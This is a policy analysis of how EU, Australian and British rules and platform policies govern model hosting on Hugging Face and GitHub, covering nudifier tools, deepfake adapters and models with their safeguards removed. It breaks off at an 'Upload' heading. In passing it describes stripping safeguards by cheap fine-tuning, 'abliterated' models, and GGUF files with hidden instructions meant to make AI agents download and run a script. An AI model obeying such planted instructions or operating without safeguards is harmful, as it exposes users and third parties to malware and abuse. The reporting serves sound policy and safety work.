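The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models affect Hugging Face indirectly, through the developers who publish there. The provider of such a model must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

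Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two of these duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and if they publish the weights along with information about the model's structure and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. A licence that prohibits commercial use doesn't qualify, so some models described as open aren't exempt.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A company that releases such a model on Hugging Face has these duties even if the licence is fully open, but Hugging Face doesn't have to check that the company has met them.

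These duties seldom apply to people who make derivatives. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

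6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount that would make someone who modifies the model a provider. Removing the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one fifty-thousandth of that amount. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models therefore exclude most people who publish models with their safeguards removed, as well as the platforms that host them.

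### What changed on 2 August 2026

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, along with the rules on prohibited AI practices and transparency. The transparency rules require that people be told when they are dealing with certain AI systems.

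The Commission can now require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is the closest the AI Act comes to a power over distribution, but the order would go to the developer. Alibaba could comply by deleting its own Qwen repositories. The more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face would remain unless their uploaders or the platform removed them.

Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that negotiators postponed the rules for high-risk systems from that date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into other products.

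#### The ban on nudifiers

The same agreement added a ban on "nudifiers", AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Virkkunen had earlier doubted that the EU needed one because she thought existing laws, starting with the DSA, went far enough. Parliament approved the ban on 16 June 2026. It was due to apply from 2 December if the member states' governments formally adopted it in the Council.

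*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) explains that the ban covers systems designed to make such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Act's prohibitions, including this one, apply to open-source systems too. According to Euronews (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

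A Space that undresses people in photographs would fall within the ban if its maker offered it on the EU market. The ban is harder to apply to an adapter that gives an image model the same ability, because the adapter is a file of weights that becomes part of a system only when someone runs it. According to The Next Web's summary, Bouchaud and Semenzin's report argues that the ban would miss the point because the tools are on Hugging Face and don't need to be apps. That is a fair criticism for downloadable weights, but it goes too far for Spaces, which are apps in every important respect.

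Authorities could also enforce the ban through the platform. Under the EU's general product safety rules, which apply to AI systems, a national authority can, if nothing else would work, order the removal of online content about a product that poses a serious risk. It could use this power to make Hugging Face take down a particular Space, and Hugging Face would have to comply even if it was neither the provider nor the distributor.

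### The Commission's examination of Hugging Face

On 30 July 2026 the Commission said it was examining findings about Hugging Face (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). AI Forensics, the European non-profit to which Bouchaud and Semenzin belong, had found that people could use tools on the site to make sexual images of others without their consent. The Commission pointed to the DSA and to the AI Act provisions due to take effect three days later. It didn't announce a formal investigation, and no public follow-up had appeared by early December.

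The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during their tests of AI models' hacking abilities, according to Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The request followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and was unrelated to sexual images.

The Commission may have done little in public because it has little direct power over Hugging Face. When users of the social network X made sexual deepfakes with its Grok chatbot, the Commission could open a DSA case itself because it supervises very large platforms. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* describes the Commission's powers to seize documents, question witnesses and impose fines. For a smaller platform, the DSA leaves enforcement to the country where the company has its main EU establishment or, if it has none, its legal representative.

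For Hugging Face that country is probably France, since its French subsidiary is in Paris, although users' contracts are with the US parent company. The regulator would then be Arcom, the French media authority. Arcom could fine Hugging Face up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or about €8 million on current revenue, for breaking the DSA. It would have to show that the company had breached a specific duty, for example by ignoring valid notices, and hosting harmful tools would not be enough on its own.

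## Does any country regulate model hosting by name?

Australia has had rules for "model distribution platforms", a category that includes Hugging Face, since 22 December 2024. These sites must act against models that people use to make child sexual abuse material or material promoting terrorism. The rules come closer to a regulatory mandate than anything in US or EU law, but they cover only a few kinds of harm.

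Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, set out the rules in an industry standard, *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2024). "Designated internet services" are most websites and apps other than social media and messaging. The regulator first asked industry associations to draft a code for these services. It rejected their draft in May 2023 because the safeguards were too weak, according to its *Explanatory Statement* (2024), and then wrote a binding standard itself.

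### Which platforms count

A model distribution platform is a designated internet service that has "a purpose which includes making available machine learning models" and allows users to upload them. The company that runs it can be based anywhere, but the standard applies only to the service it provides to people in Australia. A cloud catalogue falls outside the definition if only its owner can add models.

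Hugging Face clearly fits the definition of a model distribution platform. GitHub has disputed that it does, in letters published in the eSafety Commissioner's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). In May 2025 the regulator told GitHub that it was such a platform and was probably breaking the standard, because its terms didn't require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse. The regulator also asked about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people had used to create child abuse images. It believed that the original might no longer be on GitHub but that the same model, or a very similar one, was still there.

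GitHub replied that it had not built its site to distribute models and pointed to its limits on file size and bandwidth. The regulator answered on 5 June that distributing models need only be one purpose of a service, and that GitHub Models, a feature that gives developers access to selected AI models, was enough. It added that users could upload a model in several pieces or through Git LFS, and that it was irrelevant whether GitHub was "ill-suited" to this. GitHub then objected that GitHub Models was a separate product that accepts no uploads, and that GitHub doesn't host the models listed there. It also argued that it easily met the requirements for a social media service, which would put it under a different code. The published letters don't show how the dispute ended.

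The regulator has the better argument on the definition. Its explanatory statement expressly includes services that mainly offer code but also allow models, and people have used GitHub to share models since at least DeepNude in 2019. The regulator was less convincing when it told GitHub that "models" also include supporting code and documentation. The standard treats such files as part of the platform, but that doesn't make them models. GitHub also warned that it could not detect misuse of models it doesn't run. That is a real difficulty, but Hugging Face has it too, since neither company can see what people do with a file after they download it.

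### What the standard requires

The standard covers two classes of material. Class 1A is child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B is less extreme crime and violence, and drug-related material. All of it would be refused classification in Australia, so nobody can legally sell or advertise it there. Platforms must forbid both classes in their terms, but the duties concerning models themselves apply only to child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material.

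#### Terms of use and enforcement

The platform's terms must require the account holder to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that each model will be used to generate either kind of material. The developer of an image model might do this by removing sexual images from the training data. The terms must also let the platform delete or restrict a model that people use in this way, and suspend users or close accounts. The platform must publish these terms in plain language.

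If the platform learns that an uploader has not taken these steps, it must enforce its terms appropriately. The appropriate response depends on how serious the risk is and how many people the service reaches, so a small site might not have to do as much as Hugging Face. In court, the platform has to produce evidence of what it did.

The platform also has a duty that doesn't depend on a breach of its terms. If it learns that the account holder or somebody in Australia has used a model from the site to generate this material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. The eSafety Commissioner intended this to apply even when the person downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere. In Australia a host may therefore have to restrict a lawful model because of what somebody did with it, whereas the US and EU rules on hosts mostly depend on whether the file itself is unlawful.

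#### Risk mitigation

The platform must have systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use the service to make, find, share or store child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Where appropriate, it must also use technology to do this. The standard's examples include matching the hashes of known abuse images and detecting suspicious search terms.

A platform that finds such material on its site must remove it as soon as practicable. It must close the accounts of people who repeatedly break the rules or who distribute the material to cause harm, and keep them from opening new ones. If the material shows a serious and immediate threat to somebody in Australia, the platform must tell the police. It must also send abuse material not yet in databases of known images to an expert organisation, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

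The standard does not require model distribution platforms to test models. It also exempts them from an initial risk assessment, and unlike file-storage services, they do not have to search for known abuse images. Services that let people generate such material with AI must test their models regularly and prevent these outputs. A model distribution platform is not in that stricter category, even if it lets people run models on its own site.

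#### Complaints and reports

A model distribution platform must give people in Australia an easy way to report material and to complain that the platform is breaking the standard. They can report anything generated by a model from the site, even if the image or text was never on it. The platform must acknowledge the report promptly, investigate it unless there is good reason to think the report was made in bad faith, and tell the person the outcome.

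The regulator can demand a compliance report once a year, and the platform has two months to provide it. The report must give the number of models the platform found in breach of its terms on these two kinds of material, how it found them and what it did about them. It must also give the amount of such material found, where the platform can measure it. The regulator could not demand the first reports until 22 December 2025. Platforms must also keep compliance records for at least two years.

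### Penalties

A court can fine an individual up to 30,000 penalty units for each breach, and a company up to five times as much. At A$330 per unit, the value given in the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), the maximum for a company is:

30,000 × A$330 × 5 = A$49.5 million

The regulator can also issue a formal warning, impose a smaller fine itself, accept a binding promise to improve, or ask a court for an injunction. If a company has committed at least two breaches within 12 months and there is a significant risk to the community, the regulator can ask the Federal Court to order the company to stop providing the service in Australia. The regulator generally pursues failures in a company's systems, so a single harmful model that Hugging Face missed would be unlikely to lead to a large fine.

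Under the same guidance, companies that develop models for others to use fall into the lowest risk tier and have few duties. Australia therefore requires more of hosts than of developers, while the EU's AI Act and the frontier-model laws in California and New York require more of developers.

### The code on adult material

A second set of rules covers pornography and other material unsuitable for children, such as content about self-harm. The eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) uses the same definition of a model distribution platform. The code took effect on 9 March 2026, according to the Commissioner's web page *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

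The platform must have five things in place:

- terms or policies that tell customers to obey Australian content laws
- proportionate action against customers who don't
- a way for users to report breaches, with information about the law and the regulator
- procedures for answering the regulator promptly
- a report on compliance, if the regulator asks for one

These duties are light. A platform's existing terms may already satisfy the first duty, and the platform doesn't have to check users' ages. Breaking the code also has less immediate consequences than breaking the standard, because the regulator can seek a fine only if the company ignores a direction to comply.

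### The change to Hugging Face's terms

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has used the 2024 standard to get Hugging Face to change its terms. In November 2025 the regulator announced in *eSafety action prevents services ‘nudifying’ Australian school children* that Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. After the regulator raised its concerns, the company changed its terms to require all account holders to reduce the risk of people using their models to make this material or pro-terror material.

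Hugging Face must now enforce that term whenever it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own checks. If it doesn't take appropriate action, it could face the full range of penalties, up to A$49.5 million. The regulator did not announce a fine or a formal finding against the company. Hugging Face's rule on uploaders is part of a wider content policy.

The announcement also covered a British company that ran three "nudify" services, with about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The regulator had formally warned the company in September, and it responded by blocking Australian users. Hugging Face's change was broader in that it applied to account holders everywhere.

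The standard requires the new term to cover every model, but it is unclear whether it does. A later summary in the eSafety Commissioner's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) describes the term as applying to users who upload "powerful models". This may be loose wording, since the November announcement mentioned no such limit. But many image adapters are small files, and a term that left them out would miss some of the models most likely to cause this harm.

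No public check has shown whether uploaders follow the new term or how often Hugging Face enforces it. The nearest evidence comes from AI Forensics, whose findings on Hugging Face the European Commission is examining. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of the nine leading image tools the group tested would undress a woman in response to a plain request. The Australian standard doesn't cover sexual images of adults made without their consent, so this finding doesn't prove a breach. But it suggests that eight months after the change, many popular tools on the site still had weak safeguards against a closely related misuse.

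### How much the Australian rules can do

The duties on models would not cover most of the risks that worry AI safety researchers. A model that helps criminals break into computers does not produce child sexual exploitation material or, in most cases, pro-terror material. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist act. Hugging Face might have to restrict a model if it learned that an Australian had used the model to plan a terrorist attack with a pathogen. It would have no such duty until it learned of such use, however dangerous the biological information the model could provide.

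The rules also depend heavily on what the platform learns. Hugging Face doesn't have to test a model before or after publication, and people who make abuse images at home are unlikely to tell the company which model they used. The police or a child protection group may identify the model, but usually after the harm is done. The duty to deter and disrupt misuse could support stronger measures, such as blocking known abuse models at upload. So far, though, the regulator's public dealings with both companies have focused on their terms and their response to reports.

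A contract term is also a weak deterrent for an anonymous uploader, who can claim to have reduced the risk without doing anything. The main penalty is losing the model's page or the account. The term is still useful because it gives Hugging Face a clear reason to remove a model and gives the regulator something to enforce. But according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, the regulator, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, has argued that companies' policies and assurances don't establish whether their safeguards work, and that regulators need the power to examine the systems themselves.

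Australia may soon add broader duties. In November 2026 the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on a bill that would create a general duty of care for online services, with new rules on risk assessments and the protection of children. Its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), describes the bill as covering "seriously harmful material and conduct", which might include more than the 2024 standard does.

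### Britain's approach

Britain has focused on AI tools rather than the platforms that host them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The bill was still before the House of Lords at the end of 2025, and the offence can apply only to conduct after it comes into force, so a host would need to check whether it has.

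The offence doesn't name hosting platforms, but a company that stores a file and sends copies to users arguably possesses and supplies it. An adapter trained specifically to produce abuse images would clearly count. A general image model that some people misuse probably would not, because nobody designed it for that purpose. A prosecutor would also struggle to convict a host that didn't know what a file was for, but would have a much easier time if the host had ignored a detailed warning.

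In Britain, as in the United States, testing a model for this ability can be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child protection organisations run such tests legally. The change would help hosts get reliable evidence about a suspicious model, which the Australian rules don't provide.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services that let users see what others upload and that either have a significant number of British users or target the British market. Public repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub probably qualify. The companies would then have to assess the risk of illegal content and remove such content when they learn of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. At Hugging Face's current revenue, the limit would be £18 million.

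The Act clearly covers an abuse image in a dataset but less clearly covers a model. It defines illegal content mainly in terms of words, images, speech and sounds, and a file of weights isn't obviously any of these. Ofcom could argue that the file is illegal content if possessing it is a crime. The new offence would then matter to hosts as well as to the people who make the tools.

Australia appears to be the only country whose national rules name model hosts. California's AB 853 also covers them, but it is a state law about labelling.

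## How do the platforms decide which models to remove?

Beyond what the law requires, Hugging Face and GitHub decide for themselves which models to remove. Both have written policies and usually act only after somebody complains. Their rules depend heavily on what a model is for, which is easy to judge when an uploader advertises a tool for making fake nudes but much harder when the uploader has only removed a general-purpose model's safeguards.

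### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face bans sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also quotes two bans related to hacking. One covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other covers content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The word "designed" points to the maker's purpose. The ban on generating malicious code is harder to apply to a model, because a model does nothing until somebody enters a prompt. Almost any capable language model can write malicious code if prompted in the right way, so a literal reading would cover many of the best-known models on the site.

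The term that Australia's regulator wanted applies regardless of purpose and requires uploaders to take appropriate steps against the use of their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the term as applying to "any content", so its wording covers small image adapters as well as large models.

Hugging Face can also moderate content that its own list doesn't cover. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that lets the company do this as machine learning develops, with consent as "a core value". Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) had already described consent as central to the company's approach. The clause gives no criteria, so uploaders can't tell in advance what else the company might remove.

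GitHub has a separate rule for AI tools. It forbids projects designed to generate sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people who haven't consented, as well as projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI to make such content. A general image generator is therefore allowed, but the same program would break the rule if its owner recommended it on the project page for making fake nudes of classmates. Staff consider the project's context, including how its owner has configured and marketed it.

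GitHub is more permissive about hacking. Security researchers publish working attack code so that others can test their defences, and criminals can use the same code. GitHub allows this "dual-use" material and forbids only direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as using a repository to deliver malware to victims. It wrote the current policy after a dispute in March 2021, when it removed a researcher's code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email software. Critics suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub then asked for public comments and announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) that it explicitly permits dual-use research.

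| | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Forbids sexual content made without explicit consent | Forbids the images, and projects that encourage or suggest using AI to make them |
| Sexual material involving minors | Forbids it; uploaders must reduce the risk that others generate it with their files | Forbids the material, and projects that encourage or suggest using AI to make it |
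| Hacking | Forbids content designed for break-ins or damage, and content that attempts to generate malicious code | Allows dual-use research; forbids direct support for unlawful attacks |
| Models without safeguards | No rule that names them | No rule that names them |

Hugging Face's written rules are stricter than GitHub's on hacking but less strict on tools for making sexual images. GitHub's rules cover such a tool even if it has not produced anything yet, while Hugging Face's ban applies to sexual "content", and it is debatable whether a file of weights counts as that.

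### Complaints, sanctions and appeals

Anyone with an account can report a repository on Hugging Face from a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the user picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and adds a description. The site then opens a public discussion, where the uploader and other users can reply and outsiders can read the record. A public report suits a licence dispute much better than a complaint from a woman who has found an adapter trained on her photographs, because it would draw attention to the file. She can write to the company instead.

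Hugging Face has several options short of removal. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, when users flag a model, the company may make it less visible in feeds and rankings, ask the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disable access. Uploaders can also label a repository "Not For All Audiences", which warns visitors about violent or sexual material. Its policy provides for immediate action against clear violations, and Hugging Face can also suspend or close the uploader's account.

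GitHub also has responses short of removal. If people are widely abusing a piece of dual-use code in attacks, GitHub may first require users to log in to see it. *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (The Hacker News, 2021) reports that disabling or removing the code is a "last resort" when lesser measures won't work. GitHub sometimes negotiates with a project's owners. In the public discussion of its 2024 rule on deepfake tools, GitHub staff asked the owners of one project to keep it public but remove links to sites that distribute sexual images made without consent, and offered them more time to do it.

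An uploader who disagrees with a decision by Hugging Face can email the company's legal address. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering a complaint. An uploader who loses an account loses every model, dataset and application in it. GitHub's *Site policy documentation* lists a separate policy on appeals and reinstatement. In the EU, both companies must also follow the Digital Services Act's rules on giving reasons for decisions and handling appeals.

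### Why models are hard to moderate

Gorwa and Veale (2024) called models one of the trickiest problems that platforms have had to govern, mainly because a model can contain content and is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can look at a photograph that someone has complained about, but has to run a model to see what it produces, and the output depends on the prompt. Staff could try a hundred prompts, see nothing objectionable and still miss the one that produces a memorised photograph. Large models are also expensive to run, and an adapter does nothing without its base model, which may be in another repository or on another site.

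If moderators treat a model as a tool, its contents matter less than what people do with it. But people usually run models on their own computers, where the platform can't see how they use them, and most tools with a harmful use also have a lawful one. Moderators therefore have to rely on the evidence around the model, such as its name, its sample pictures, the text on its page and what the uploader has said elsewhere. They can check this evidence quickly, but the uploader controls most of it.

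The study examined incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and identified several practices that the industry had developed in response. Gorwa and Veale thought all of them important but limited:

- **Licensing.** A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but somebody has to discover a breach and act on it. As Chae and colleagues found, most of the popular models on Hugging Face don't have a use policy at all.
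- **Restrictions on access and use.** Gating puts off casual users and records who asked for a file. A dishonest user can accept the conditions and ignore them.
- **Automated moderation.** Software can recognise known malware or a known illegal image. It is much worse at telling what an unfamiliar model is for.
- **Open policy development.** GitHub publishes proposed rule changes as pull requests, on which anyone can comment. The people who do so are mostly programmers, and seldom the people whom a misused tool harms.

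Gorwa and Veale recommended that platforms use their resources better so that they could become a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point". They wanted the companies to be able to do this work before governments relied on them for it.

### Early decisions

In July 2019, GitHub applied a rule about content to a tool when it removed copies of DeepNude. The program's creator had withdrawn it after a public outcry, and other people had then posted copies on GitHub. GitHub said that it didn't monitor uploads proactively but did investigate reports of abuse, and it disabled the copies for breaking its ban on sexually obscene material. The ban was about pictures and text, but the repositories held code and a model.

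GitHub proposed a rule for such tools five years later. On 10 April 2024 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, put GitHub on its annual list of companies that it accuses of enabling abuse. NCOSE (2024) complained in a letter of lax enforcement and a 20 per cent increase in "nudification" repositories. Eight days after the list came out, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) opened a 30-day public consultation, though it isn't clear that the campaign prompted it. The proposal also covered tools for disinformation, which GitHub's current rule on AI tools doesn't mention.

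Hugging Face's first widely debated case was GPT-4chan, in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, had trained a language model on posts from a 4chan message board where racist abuse is common. He then let bots run by the model post thousands of messages there without telling the board's users. Researchers objected that he had experimented on people without their consent and that others could use the model to produce hate speech. Hugging Face at first left the weights online with a warning but switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser, and later it blocked downloads too. Delangue called the experiment inappropriate, and under the company's notice, using the model for hate speech or spam counted as misuse. Kilcher answered that his critics hadn't pointed to any actual harm.

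Kilcher's conduct seems to have strongly influenced the company's decision. If he had uploaded the same weights for a study of online extremism and never released the bots, Hugging Face might well have settled for the warning. Judging intent by conduct is defensible, but Kilcher's conduct made little difference to the risk, because anyone with the weights could have run the same bots.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that in 2023 the site removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden. If the Biden models used the same underlying project, the licence clause that Hugging Face's staff had cited should have applied to them too. Political pressure could explain the difference. A simpler possible explanation is that somebody had complained about the Xi models and nobody had complained about the Biden models.

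### Models of real people

Most of the recent criticism of Hugging Face concerns adapters that make an image model generate pictures of a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 such adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 per cent of the adapters depicted women.

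Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 because of pressure from payment processors. Users had already copied many of the models, and by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face had no rule against models simply for imitating a real person. Such a rule would also exclude models that can be used for satire, such as those of politicians. But Civitai's ban had spared it from judging each model's purpose, which Hugging Face now had to do for thousands of files.

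In July 2025 the AI policy publication Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which described models for making sexual images of celebrities, including one that referred to an actress at the age of 15. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models in the article. By 24 July the company had removed some of them, but the model that referred to the actress at 15 was still online, as were the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. Hugging Face later removed that model.

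When Transformer returned to the subject in June 2026, it found a user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around US politics, including a former member of Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress from both parties and a senior judge. Most of the uploaders from the previous year still had accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. The company didn't reply before publication.

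Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* argues that all this material breaks Hugging Face's ban on sexual content made without explicit consent. An adapter is arguably not sexual content itself, but the file names showed that these adapters were for use with a base model that people mainly use for pornography. Hugging Face could have seen this without running anything. Its own policy was enough to justify removal, although the United States had no ban on distributing such tools and Britain had passed one but not yet brought it into force.

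These cases suggest that the company's enforcement is a bigger problem than its rules. Removing the files on a journalist's list doesn't stop the same uploader from adding more, and Hugging Face had the power to close the uploaders' accounts. But without figures on its removals, nobody outside the company can tell how many similar models it takes down before a journalist finds them.

### Tools that run in the browser

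In July 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin shifted their focus from downloadable files to Spaces, which are applications that often run on Hugging Face's own computers. The company therefore can't argue that the harm happens on somebody else's machine, and it could check the applications' inputs and outputs.

To find out whether the people who build Spaces check inputs and outputs themselves, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent had any check on the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The language model may have misread some of the code, and a Space's code wouldn't show a check inside the underlying model. The second limitation matters less because many of the leading image tools complied in the group's undressing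 test.

They also wanted to know what people ask such tools to do. They put up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Nothing about these Spaces advertised sexual use. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and used another AI model to classify them:

1,081 × 73% ≈ 790 sexual requests

790 × 83% ≈ 655 requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture

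790 × 6.7% ≈ 53 sexual requests involving a minor

Only 3.6 per cent of the requests involved a recognisable person, so the celebrity cases in the news are a small part of the problem. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 per cent a lower bound because Spaces openly labelled for sexual use would attract more of these requests. That is plausible for those Spaces, but it doesn't make the figure a lower bound for image editing across the site. The researchers recorded nothing that would identify repeat visitors, so a few people who reworded their requests and tried again after an error could have raised the percentage. Even if the true figure were half as high, it would be hard for Hugging Face to treat abuse of these tools as rare.

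The researchers gave Hugging Face their findings before publishing them. In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### Models with their safeguards removed

Hugging Face can act decisively when a file would harm the person who downloads it. In November 2026 the security site Malspark reported five repositories with malicious GGUF files. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirmed from Hugging Face's own data that the platform had disabled all five by 29 November. Several had been presented as models without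 safeguards, presumably because many people look for those.

A model that really has had its safeguards removed is a harder case, because it matches its description and the person who downloads it wants it. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". That is about 0.2 per cent of the models on the site. The count is based on uploaders' labels, so it misses models whose uploaders didn't mention the change. It also includes small models that could do little harm even without safeguards.

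In early October Hugging Face removed one of these models, whose name described it as for offensive cyber operations. Several others from the same uploader stayed on the site. People could download one closely related model, without those words in its name, after accepting some conditions. Its uploader claims it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. In November another account still offered a model whose page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others.

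The removal fits a test of declared purpose, since the policy bans content "designed" for break-ins and the model's name indicated that it was designed for them. By that test, the model advertised for offensive security should have been removed too, though perhaps nobody had reported it. If a platform judges models by their names, uploaders can easily avoid removal by publishing the same weights under a different name.

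#### The choice of test

Hugging Face could instead test how a model behaves, for example by measuring how often it refuses harmful requests. This would be harder to evade. But developers often publish an early version of a model before training it to refuse anything, and researchers use these versions to study training. A ban on models that don't refuse would cover these versions too. Hugging Face could exempt them by banning only models whose safeguards have been removed, but it would then treat two models that comply with harmful requests equally often differently, because only one had safeguards to remove.

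Hugging Face's rule on minimising the risk of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material fits these models better than its rule on hacking. Someone who takes a model that refuses to write bomb-making instructions for terrorists and alters it to comply with every request has increased that risk. On a plain reading, many uploaders of such models are breaking the policy, whatever they intended. They could answer that the "appropriate" steps under the rule depend on how much the model can contribute to the risk, which would protect uploaders of the weakest models but not of the most capable ones. There is no public sign that Hugging Face has applied the rule in this way.

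#### Critics and defenders

Critics argue that the models have become too capable for the platforms to remain so tolerant. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that open-weight models were almost as good as the leading closed ones and that anyone could now have such abilities "with no guardrails". His company has an interest in the warning because it sells protection against hackers, but independent tests support part of what he said. In September Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request. Known flaws usually have a fix, so the attacks would mainly threaten people who haven't updated their browsers.

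Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he argues that hosting a copy with them already removed on a popular site also reaches people who couldn't or wouldn't do that work. He thinks somebody needs to raise this with Hugging Face. The strength of his argument depends on how many would-be attackers are put off by a little extra work, which neither side has measured.

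Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing safeguards from models, calls the safeguards "censorship". He sees an altered model as just an "answering machine" that responds to whatever people ask, and he holds its users responsible for what they do with the answers. He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting. He is well placed to know who asks him for help, but not who downloads the finished models, and Hugging Face's download counts don't record why people download them.

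The argument for unrestricted models is stronger in security work. Woodward himself agrees that they help professionals investigate flaws. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model after the July break-in is weaker support for publishing versions that refuse nothing, because the company gave no indication that anyone had removed that model's safeguards.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, particularly since nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for something between a model that its developer controls completely and one with almost no limits. A security team might then use a model that discusses attack code freely but still refuses to help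 with terrorism or child abuse. If Hugging Face accepted only such derivatives, its staff would have to check which refusals an uploader had left in place, and the law may forbid them to do so for child abuse material.

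## At which steps could a platform limit the spread of a model?

Hugging Face and GitHub mostly remove a model after somebody complains, by which time many people may already have the file. A platform could also act during upload, storage, search and download, and to a small extent after download. Few of these controls would stop a determined person, but most would slow down casual users or help staff find the models that need a closer look.

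### Upload

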